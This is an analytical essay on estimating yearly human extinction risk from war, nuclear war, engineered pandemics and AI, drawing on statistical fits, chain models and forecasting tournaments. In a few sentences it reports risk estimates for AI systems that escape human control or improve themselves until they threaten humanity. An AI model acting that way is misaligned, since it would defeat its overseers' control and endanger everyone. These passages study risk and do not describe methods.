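War deaths require less extrapolation, since the world wars killed a few per cent of humanity. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo fitted 111 types of distribution to yearly combatant deaths, as a share of world population, in the deadliest tenth of years since 1816. The median estimate of yearly extinction risk was 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 1 in 16 trillion.

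A power law fitted to the same data gives 0.0122% a year, about two billion times higher. The researcher Stephen Clare had earlier found almost exactly the same figure using estimates by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller. Under Braumoeller's power law, which Grilo also quotes, any one war has a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 8 billion people.

Grilo has a good reason to distrust the power law at this scale. Under it, a war that has killed 800 million people is as likely to reach 8 billion deaths as a war that has killed 8 billion is to reach 80 billion, which is more people than exist. The curve must bend somewhere, but Grilo's median is a poor guide to where. When he averaged the first 33 distributions on his list, he got about one in 10 trillion. Adding the 34th, which gave 0.0219%, raised the average to about 0.0006%. He prefers the median because a single outlier can dominate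 an average, whereas Clare prefers some kind of average. Over a single year, averaging is the right way to combine rates if each model is weighted correctly. Grilo's very low figure requires giving the power law practically no weight, and it isn't much of a reason to do so that most distributions in a software library differ from it.

Grilo's follow-up, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), used records from 1400 to 2000 that include civilian deaths. The results ranged from zero to about 5% a year, even after excluding the highest and lowest twentieth. Grilo points out that 5% a year can't be right, because at that rate humanity would have had less than one chance in 20 trillion of surviving those six centuries. He therefore fitted power laws to progressively smaller sets of the worst years. He got roughly Clare's figure when he included nearly half of all the years, and 9 × 10⁻¹²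 a year when he included only the worst 32.

Grilo argues that the worst years are the most relevant to extinction and that 32 of them are enough. But after he corrected for missing records, the very worst years all fell in the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War, so the 32 data points may reflect little more than one war. The correction is also large, as he assumes that the surviving records from 1400 include only 4% of the deaths.

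Clare mainly objects that new technology changes the distribution. He thinks the Second World War was so large partly because of globalisation and weapons such as machine guns and bombs, and that the range of possible wars has shifted again since. Grilo replies that weapons improved throughout those six centuries without any clear rise in the share of humanity killed. Better weapons may deter attacks, and people get better at protecting themselves.

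Statistics on past wars can't settle this. Clauset (2020) describes a classic model by Lewis Fry Richardson in which wars start at random, their sizes follow a power law, and these rules never change. In earlier work that Grilo quotes, Clauset found that neither the violence of 1914–1945 nor the relative peace since then would be unusual under unchanging rules. However, this means only that a change would be hard to detect. Only 55 of Grilo's 601 years come after Hiroshima, and none includes a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Such a war could also block sunlight and cause famine in countries far from the fighting, which no weapon before 1945 could do.

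### How often might a nuclear war start?

A step-by-step model replaces the curve with a chain of conditional probabilities. For nuclear war, the yearly extinction rate is roughly

λ = W × E × F × X,

where W is the yearly chance of a nuclear war, E is the chance that it becomes an all-out war, F is the chance that an all-out war causes a global famine, and X is the chance that nobody survives the famine. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

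Most published work is about W, for which there are several yearly rates. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) brings many of them together:

| Basis | Event | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| One wartime use in 74 years | Any nuclear war | 1.4% |
| Rethink Priorities' combined estimate | Any nuclear war | 1.1% |
| Rethink Priorities' combined estimate | US–Russia nuclear war | 0.38% |
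| Model of false alarms (2013) | Accidental US–Russia nuclear war | 0.9% (0.02–7%) |
| Expert survey (2008) | Nuclear war killing at least 1 million | 0.39% |
| Expert survey (2008) | Nuclear war killing at least 1 billion | 0.12% |
| Expert survey (2008) | Extinction from nuclear war | 0.011% |

The 1.4% figure is based on a single war, which took place when only one country had nuclear weapons and nobody could retaliate. The combined estimates also use predictions by professional forecasters, which tended to be lower.

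*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how false alarms could start a war by leading leaders to believe they are under attack. When a satellite or radar picks up what looks like a missile, American officers hold a conference to check it. If a second type of sensor confirms the signal, they hold a more senior conference, and if they are confident enough, they brief the president. Leaders then have at most about half an hour, and sometimes almost no time, to decide whether to launch before a real attack could prevent a coordinated response.

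Barrett and colleagues estimate how often false alarms would get that far and multiply that by the chance that leaders would launch. They do this separately for calm periods and crises, because they assume that one type of sensor would be enough to justify a launch in a crisis. For the frequency of false alarms, they had public data from the American system for 1977–1983. But no leader has launched in response to a false alarm, so the chance of a launch is largely a matter of judgement. This helps explain why the top of their 90% range is 350 times the bottom. The top, 7% a year, is hard to believe as a long-run average, because at that rate the two countries would have had less than a 1% chance of avoiding such a war since 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb.

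### What near misses show

Near misses seem to offer more data. In 1960, an American warning system reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty after its radar picked up the rising Moon. The following year, a bomber broke apart over North Carolina, and one of its two bombs went through three of its four arming steps. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018), a working paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, sets out 14 ways a nuclear war could start and compiles 60 historical incidents that might have led to one.

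Sixty incidents in 73 years is about 0.8 a year. If each had a 1% chance of becoming a nuclear war, the yearly rate would be about 0.8%, while a chance of 1 in 10,000 would make it about 0.008%. The incidents don't show which chance is closer to the truth. Rethink Priorities notes that several false alarms ended when staff found no other sign of an attack and concluded that the equipment was at fault. That could mean that the safeguards work, although many near misses look like lucky escapes.

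Counting near misses doesn't even lower the upper limit on the yearly chance of nuclear war. If none of the 60 incidents led to war, then at the usual 95% confidence level the chance of war per incident was below about 5%. Multiplied by 0.8 incidents a year, this gives a limit of about 4% a year. But 73 years without a nuclear war give the same limit without any information about near misses. To learn more from an incident, researchers need to know how close it came to war, for example how many independent safeguards were left and how often each fails.

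### Escalation, soot and famine

Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) distinguishes between a conventional war turning nuclear and a limited nuclear war becoming all-out. The second is E, for which there are no past cases. Dividing the 2008 survey's yearly rate for wars that kill a billion people by its rate for wars that kill a million gives about 31%, a rough idea of what experts believed about E.

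The next step depends on smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields. Soot could rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world, an effect known as nuclear winter. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the research and describes a continuing dispute between modelling teams. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Reisner and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects. The two teams therefore disagree mainly about the fires and smoke, a step that comes before the question of how crops and people would cope.

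Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. The survey's answers are much more pessimistic, with an extinction rate about 9% as high as the rate for wars that kill a billion people. Grilo puts the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 200,000 times lower than the survey's figure. Grilo reads Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* as 5 × 10⁻⁶, which lies between the two.

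### Multiplying the chain

Such gaps don't require wild disagreement about every step. The inputs below are illustrative, but each is within the range that an informed person might defend:

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war starts this year (W) | 0.2% | 2% |
| It becomes all-out (E) | 5% | 50% |
| It causes a global famine (F) | 10% | 90% |
| Nobody survives the famine (X) | 0.001% | 1% |
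| **Yearly extinction rate** | **1 in 10 billion** | **1 in 11,000** |

The high result is 900,000 times the low one. The first three steps account for a factor of 900, and the last for a factor of 1,000. Better data on false alarms could narrow the range for the first step, but the total would remain very uncertain until researchers better understood how small groups of survivors would fare.

All four inputs are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. If the errors are independent, and each range is a 90% interval for a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then the 90% interval for the product runs from about 2 in a billion to 5 in a million a year. The median, which is the product of the four middle guesses, is about 1 in 10 million. The average is about 18 times higher because a few combinations of high inputs account for most of it. The average is the right figure to use as a single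 probability for the coming year, so quoting the median would understate the risk.

### When the steps depend on each other

Errors in different steps may not be independent. Someone who is too optimistic about leaders' restraint will probably underestimate both the chance of war and the chance of escalation.

The events themselves can also depend on one another. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by dividing the contest into six stages and giving him a 50% chance of surviving each one. But a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was more likely to survive the later ones, so Trump's chance should have risen with each stage he survived.

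If one nuclear war in ten became all-out and caused a global famine, and the other nine did neither, each outcome would have a 10% chance. Multiplying those chances gives 1%, but the true chance of both is 10%. In reality, a war between the countries with the two largest arsenals would be more likely than most to do both. Past disasters were often linked too. Steinhardt notes that famine had probably weakened Europeans before the Black Death arrived.

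A chain's estimate can also be too low because it leaves out other routes to the same outcome. In the one above, everybody who survives the famine lives on, but a pandemic or a second war might follow while the survivors are still weak. A complete estimate would add up the rates for all such routes, including any that nobody has thought of.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identify a problem with all very low estimates. If a calculation puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

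P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on getting them right. Even if every calculation is correct, an argument can fail because its background theory is wrong or its model leaves out something important.

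Suppose there is a 1% chance that past wars are the wrong guide for Grilo's first estimate, and that the yearly risk in that case is one in a million. The total yearly risk is then about 1 in 100 million, some 157,000 times his figure of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴. To keep the total near his figure, one would have to be almost certain both that the method was right and that the risk would be tiny even if it wasn't. Grilo does say the figure is a starting point based on history and not his final view.

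Errors can go in either direction, but when an estimate is this close to zero, the true risk can be much higher and only slightly lower. The correction barely affects a moderate estimate, such as a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war. It also doesn't prove that the risk of extinction is high, because P(X | not A) is itself a judgement. Grilo argues that models deserve less weight when they predict a risk far higher than history suggests. That is reasonable for a distribution that yields 5% a year, but it can't justify a figure of 1 in 16 trillion. A second, independent argument for a low risk would help more, since both arguments would have to be wrong for the risk to be high. The best one would probably be a detailed study of who would survive a nuclear winter and how.

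### Is the nuclear risk rising?

The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from a peak of more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500 in a 2023 count that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. The United States and Russia hold 89% of them. Grilo cites an estimate that the area a nuclear first strike could destroy has fallen by 89% since 1962. Smaller arsenals should make global famine and extinction less likely after a war. But the risk hasn't fallen in proportion, because Xia and colleagues estimate that a war between India and Pakistan, which have only a few hundred warheads between them, could kill 2 billion people.

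The chance of a war starting, however, has probably risen in recent years. ÓhÉigeartaigh points to rising tension between nuclear powers, more threatening language, the decline of arms-control treaties, and new technology, such as AI in military decisions, that could upset the balance between them. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026 at the end of its only permitted extension. North Korea became the ninth nuclear-armed state with its first test in 2006. Nine states make 36 possible pairs of opponents, up from ten when China became the fifth in 1964, although most of those pairs have little reason to fight.

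The yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war is therefore probably lower than it was in the 1980s, mainly because today's smaller arsenals could burn fewer cities, but it has probably risen over the past decade. How much it has risen depends largely on how much time the nuclear powers spend in crisis. In Barrett and colleagues' model, a crisis makes a mistaken launch more likely even if arsenals don't grow.

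## Asking forecasters and experts

Every model of extinction includes guessed numbers, such as the chance that a global famine kills everyone. Researchers can also ask people directly how likely extinction is, without using a model. People can draw on any evidence they know and consider every cause at once. But nobody has been able to learn from a wrong forecast of extinction, and the answers depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded.

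### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known exercise of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions, and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate or existential risk in general. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses these numbers but also lists answers from 88 superforecasters to the questions about AI, so Anderson's count must be the correct one.

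*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament, which it treats as the gold standard for forecasts of biological catastrophe. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated the questions again and revised their answers. There were 59 questions. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years.

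It is hard to reward people for predicting extinction accurately, because nobody would be alive to receive the reward if it happened, and forecasters would have to wait until 2100 to learn that it hadn't. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already argued that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts, predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and were scored on how close these predictions were. They could also win prizes for persuasive written reasons.

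Participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower risks. The five AI experts in the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all 29 who answered. This would be a reason to trust the lower figures if people who are good at predicting other people's opinions are also good at predicting the distant future, but nobody knows whether they are. Hadshar adds that the two groups were equally good at predicting the experts, and that the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community that often discusses forecasts.

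### The answers

The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, reported that the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median expert 6%. For catastrophe, the medians were 9% and 20%. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2100 is 78 years, so the constant yearly rates of extinction that match these answers are

−ln(0.99)/78 ≈ 0.013% and −ln(0.94)/78 ≈ 0.08%,

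or about 1 in 7,800 and 1 in 1,300.

A sixfold gap looks modest beside the disagreements between models of war, but the medians hide most of the disagreement. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts each participant's answer to a yearly rate. The median for the two groups together is 0.029%. The 5th percentile is about 0.000013% and the 95th is 0.86%, roughly 67,600 times higher. (These figures leave out five superforecasters who gave extinction a probability of exactly zero.)

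The mean is 0.165% a year, almost six times the median. The mean is the right figure for a single year for someone who trusts every participant equally, for the same reason as in the nuclear chain. But it depends on a few people's answers. The highest was about 4% a year, or a 96% chance of extinction by 2100, and that answer alone accounts for about a sixth of the mean.

Four months of argument did little to bring the two sides together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, suggests that participants were looking for evidence to support what they already believed, especially on questions about a future so distant that they would never be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried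 everyone else was.

Participants offered more mundane explanations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually concerned about AI. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with, and found that many superforecasters thought recent AI progress was hype. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements instead of 59 questions. Another participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, remembered spending about 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast. He said he then often waited more than a week for a reply, and by then he had forgotten the details.

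The experts weren't a random sample of their professions either. According to other comments there, 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The 6% is therefore the median of a group that probably included more worried people than a typical group of virologists or AI researchers would. The superforecasters' weakness was that most of them were thinking about unfamiliar technology in their spare time.

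### Forecasts for several dates

Converting to 0.013% a year assumes that the risk is the same every year. The participants didn't have to assume this, because the organisers asked separately about 2030, 2050 and 2100. The differences between their answers give some information about when they thought the risk would be higher or lower.

Suppose that a forecaster puts the chance of extinction by time t₁ at F₁ and the chance by a later time t₂ at F₂. The chance of surviving to t₁ is 1 − F₁, and the chance of surviving to t₂ is 1 − F₂. If the hazard rate between the two dates is a constant λ, then

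1 − F₂ = (1 − F₁) e^(−λ(t₂ − t₁)),

which rearranges to

λ = ln[(1 − F₁)/(1 − F₂)] / (t₂ − t₁).

If the rate varies between the two dates, the formula gives its average.

The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.01% by 2030, 0.3% by 2050 and 1% by 2100. Between the ends of 2050 and 2100, this gives ln(0.997/0.99)/50, or about 0.014% a year. The table applies the same formula to several sets of medians that Hadshar reports, counting from the start of 2023:

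| Median forecast | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: extinction, any cause | 0.0013% | 0.015% | 0.014% |
| Superforecasters: extinction from AI | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| AI experts: extinction from AI | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Superforecasters: extinction from nuclear war | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0013% |
| Superforecasters: extinction from natural causes other than disease | 0.00005% | 0.00005% | 0.00006% |
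| Superforecasters: catastrophe, any cause | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.11% |

The forecasts imply that the yearly risk rises, at least at first. The superforecasters' total rises about twelvefold after 2030 and then stays level, though their figures for AI and nuclear war continue to rise after 2050. The AI experts' estimate of the risk from AI rises more than twentyfold and then falls by about a quarter. One would expect this pattern if the danger came mainly from a single transition that had probably happened by mid-century.

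By the superforecasters' own forecasts, the risk of extinction in 2026 is about 0.0013%, a tenth of what you get by spreading their 1% evenly over the years to 2100.

The superforecasters' rate for natural causes is almost perfectly flat, at around 1 in 2 million a year, which makes sense because asteroids and volcanoes should be about as dangerous in 2080 as they are now. The rate is also below the limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's long survival. The superforecasters could evidently scale a tiny probability to the length of the period, so the rise in the other rows probably reflects a real expectation that technology will become more dangerous.

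However, the rise in the total depends almost entirely on the median answer for 2030, which was 0.01%. If it had been 0.1%, the three rates would have been 0.013%, 0.010% and 0.014%, with no clear trend. Few people have a clear sense of the difference between one chance in a thousand and one in ten thousand.

The forecasters' answers about nuclear extinction also fit poorly with their answers about nuclear catastrophe, which imply a yearly rate of about 0.06% until 2030, 0.07% from then until 2050 and 0.04% after that. Over the same period, their implied yearly rate of nuclear extinction rises tenfold. For both sets of answers to hold, the chance that a nuclear catastrophe kills everyone would have to rise about 14-fold, from 0.2% before 2030 to nearly 3% after 2050. Some forecasters may expect much deadlier arsenals, but it seems more likely that many of them picked a very small number for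 2030 and a larger, still small one for 2100.

The rates for the separate causes also don't add up to the total. For 2031–2050, AI, nuclear war and natural causes together make up only about a seventh of the superforecasters' rate for all causes, and engineered pathogens add very little. This is partly because medians don't add. If one forecaster worries only about AI, a second only about war and a third only about pathogens, all three will give a high total, but the median for each cause will be low. So subtracting the AI row from the total doesn't give the rate for everything else.

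### Thirty-eight questions with known answers

Some of the tournament's other questions were about the near future. The institute scored the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025, out of a total of 172 when each part of a question is counted separately. It published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

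Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. On three standard tests of AI models, superforecasters had given the actual results a 7% to 20% chance, and experts 21% to 44%.

They overestimated progress in climate technology, though, and the experts did so by more. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. Over all the questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than simply predicting no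 change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts worked much better than relying on one person, but it was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

The institute had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy and their long-term forecasts. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

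The misses on AI are still relevant, because expecting slow progress is one reason to expect little danger this century. But a survey after the tournament suggests that differences over the pace of progress were a minor part of the disagreement. The superforecasters surveyed gave a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When asked to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, they raised it to 1%, while the AI experts went from 2% to 6%. So even if the Olympiad result had made a superforecaster certain that general AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate would still be a sixth of the experts'. Most of the disagreement is about what such a system would do, and mathematics contests provide little evidence about that.

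The extinction forecasts are almost impossible to score. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 1% over the experts' 6% by a factor of only 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05.

### One in 20 or one in 15 million

In a separate experiment, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the experts' 6%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers as "a 1-in-X chance". According to titotal, the median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

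The first of those changes was by a factor of 750,000. The public's estimate of the yearly risk fell from 0.066% to about 1 in 1.2 billion, although nothing about the world had changed between the two surveys.

titotal attributes the fall to anchoring, the tendency of uncertain estimates to drift towards whatever number is already in mind. In a well-known experiment, people gave higher estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations if they had just seen a roulette wheel stop at a high number. The lightning example works as an anchor of this kind, and the "1-in-X" format may be another, because people mostly meet it in connection with lotteries and freak accidents. Percentages can anchor people too. In everyday life they nearly always lie between 1 and 99, so 1% feels like the lowest sensible answer, and a person who wants to say "very unlikely" may choose it without meaning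 one in a hundred.

People may also choose a figure like 5% out of modesty. titotal imagines a man called Ed who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure there won't be one, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 0.007%, roughly 700 times lower.

The lower answer isn't credible either. A rate of 1 in 1.2 billion a year is about 2,000 times lower than the upper estimate of the extinction rate for a typical mammal species, even though it is supposed to include nuclear war and AI as well as natural risks. Humans are much harder to wipe out than most mammals, but probably not 2,000 times harder. Since the public's two answers are so far apart and each follows its own anchor, neither is useful as an estimate of λ.

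It is not known whether wording affects specialists' answers in the same way. An employee of the institute, replying to comments on its announcement, expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, because most experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still be very large. If different wording lowered the experts' median by a factor of 100, far less than 750,000, their yearly rate would fall from 0.08% to 0.0008%.

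The experiment also changed the format and the examples at the same time. One commenter suggested separating their effects by showing some people percentages alongside very rare events, and others "1-in-X" odds alongside common ones such as coin flips. This would be worth doing with superforecasters and experts too, because it costs little and the result would affect how much to trust the yearly rates people quote from the tournament.

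### The Lancet Commission

The 2022 answers were in the news again in October 2026, when a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published a review of 17 threats to global health this century. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the commission saw "extinction potential" in two of them: malicious uses of AI, including the creation of biological weapons, and nuclear war followed by famine. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely to matter before 2100. It also excluded mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger.

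According to Anderson, the commission relied on expert opinion and the 2022 tournament for its probabilities. It put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4% according to superforecasters and 3% according to AI specialists. These are the tournament's medians after rounding, so they come from the same people and are not an independent estimate.

The figures don't fit the commission's category well either. The commission describes the threat as malicious use, but the tournament's question covered extinction from AI by any route, including systems that escape human control without any malicious person involved. The participants also answered before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute went back to a few of them in May 2023 and found that most didn't want to change their forecasts, but the commission used the numbers three years after that.

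An estimate of the total yearly risk has to include some risk from mirror life, even though nobody can quantify it, because omitting it is equivalent to setting it at zero. The omission is understandable in a review that ranks threats by measurable loss of health.

### More than 10% within a decade

A month earlier, Evan Hubinger had given a much higher figure. He leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems behave in accordance with human goals. On 9 September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next ten years at more than 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces his post.

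Anderson notes that this is over three times the chance that the AI experts in the tournament gave for the whole century. For the same decade, September 2026 to September 2036, the rates in the table for the AI experts imply about a 0.3% chance of extinction from AI. Hubinger's figure is more than 30 times that, and more than a thousand times the chance implied by the superforecasters' answers.

Timing probably explains most of the gap between Hubinger and the experts. When the AI experts assumed that general AI would arrive by 2070, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%. Someone who accepted that figure and expected the dangerous period to fall entirely within the next ten years would put the risk for the decade at about 6%, not so far from Hubinger's 10%. Four years of faster progress than the participants predicted are a good reason to expect the risk sooner, but a weaker reason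 to raise the total.

Hubinger's 10% risk over ten years would be 1.05% a year if it were spread evenly, but he considers the risk from existing models low. He worries that more capable systems will improve themselves until they threaten humanity, and he says Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Most of his 10% therefore comes from the launch of superintelligence, so it would be a mistake to treat 1% as his estimate for the coming year or to cite him for adding 1% a year to the background rate.

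The post gives one person's judgement and doesn't break the estimate into steps. Hubinger knows far more about current AI systems than most of the tournament's participants did in 2022. But people who think AI is likely to kill everyone are more likely to choose a career in preventing it, so experts in this field are partly selected for believing the risk is high.

Other well-known estimates are even harder to convert to yearly rates. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists guesses at "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, from around 20% (Elon Musk) to 99.99% (the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). Some people use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. A probability with no end date can't be converted to a yearly rate. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts p(doom) at 10–20%, told CNN that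 anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

### Surveys beside models

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of existential hazard. They rated each method on its rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for a small research group, and usefulness for policy. They found no single best method. The doomsday argument, for instance, is very easy to use but got the lowest rating on the other three criteria, though they thought it could help people choose a starting estimate before looking at the evidence.

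They did think researchers should make more use of structured ways of questioning experts. Their main example is the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates and reasons, see a summary of what the others said, and revise their answers over several rounds. They also complained that researchers often keep citing badly made estimates when better ones exist.

The tournament came after their review and matches much of what they recommended. Its participants had different kinds of expertise, wrote down their reasons and had several chances to revise, which makes it clearly better than the informal 2008 poll behind the often-quoted 19% chance of extinction this century. Its organisers also used the same definition of extinction for each cause and asked about several dates. The interval formula can't be applied to most published estimates, because they give only one date.

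The tournament did less well on ease of use, since it required 169 people and four months, and half of the experts dropped out. The participants' failure to agree is less of a drawback than it seems, because models disagree just as badly, and a single published model gives only its own answer, so readers can't see how uncertain the result is. Beard and colleagues mention two analyses of the risk that influenza research might cause a pandemic, which used the same simple model but produced probabilities more than seven orders of magnitude apart. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the tournament's answers were fewer than five orders of magnitude apart.

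Surveys don't replace models, because respondents still have to base their estimates on something. On natural pandemics, where centuries of records exist, superforecasters and experts gave fairly similar answers, and Astral Codex Ten described both as reasonable readings of the historical data. They disagreed about events that had never happened. To estimate the risk of extinction by 2100, an expert on crop failure, for example, must also guess at missile warnings, escalation and the behaviour of survivors, then multiply the guesses in their head. It would be better to ask that expert only how many people could find food after a nuclear winter, and to use the answer as one step in a model.

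## Biotechnology and the yearly risk from engineered pandemics

Natural epidemics such as the Black Death have killed a large share of humanity, but none has come close to killing everyone. Researchers worry that somebody could engineer a worse one. Nine governments control all the world's nuclear weapons, but hundreds of thousands of people have some experience with genetic techniques. The yearly risk from engineered pandemics therefore depends on both how many people could cause one and how deadly it would be.

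### Clancy's yearly rates

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, considers whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers. To work this out, he needed a yearly rate for engineered pandemics, and he took it from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, using answers from up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts. The organisers had asked for the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and had asked the same about all other pathogens. Clancy turned the answers into an average rate for each period:

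| Median forecast of a pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: engineered pathogen | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Experts: engineered pathogen | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Superforecasters: other pathogen | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Experts: other pathogen | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

Both groups expected engineered pandemics to become more likely after 2030. Clancy treats this as weak evidence because most of the changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the medians.

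The steep fall in the experts' rates after 2050 overstates how much safer they expected biotechnology to become. Someone who expects AI to transform the world by 2060 may give a low chance of a pandemic by 2100 for that reason alone, without thinking that biotechnology will be any safer. Clancy corrected for this using the participants' own forecasts of extinction and of economic growth above 15% a year, which he took as a sign of transformative AI. If neither happens first, the experts' rates for engineered pandemics become 0.18%, 0.41% and 0.13%. The rate still falls after 2050, but by about two-thirds instead of six-sevenths.

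Clancy then simplified the forecasts to compare the world before and after dangerous techniques become widely available. In his model, the risk stays at one level until a certain date, then jumps to a higher level and stays there until something transforms civilisation. He looked for dates and levels that reproduced the forecasts for all three years. Several combinations fitted, and he chose fairly dangerous ones but avoided any with a very short, sharp peak. He calls the period after the jump the "time of perils". Other writers use this name for the idea that total existential risk is high now and will later fall.

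| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous period begins | about 2038 | about 2037 |
| Yearly chance that a given person dies in an engineered pandemic, before | 0.002% | 0.0075% |
| The same, after | 0.0041% | 0.0460% |
| Yearly rate of extinction by engineered pathogen, before | about 0 | about 0 |
| The same, after | 0.0002% | 0.0228% |

Before rounding, the two extinction rates are 0.00016% and 0.02286%, or 1 in 625,000 and about 1 in 4,400. The experts' rate is therefore about 140 times higher. (One passage of Clancy's report gives 0.00385% for the experts, apparently by mistake, since the tables before and after it use 0.02286%.)

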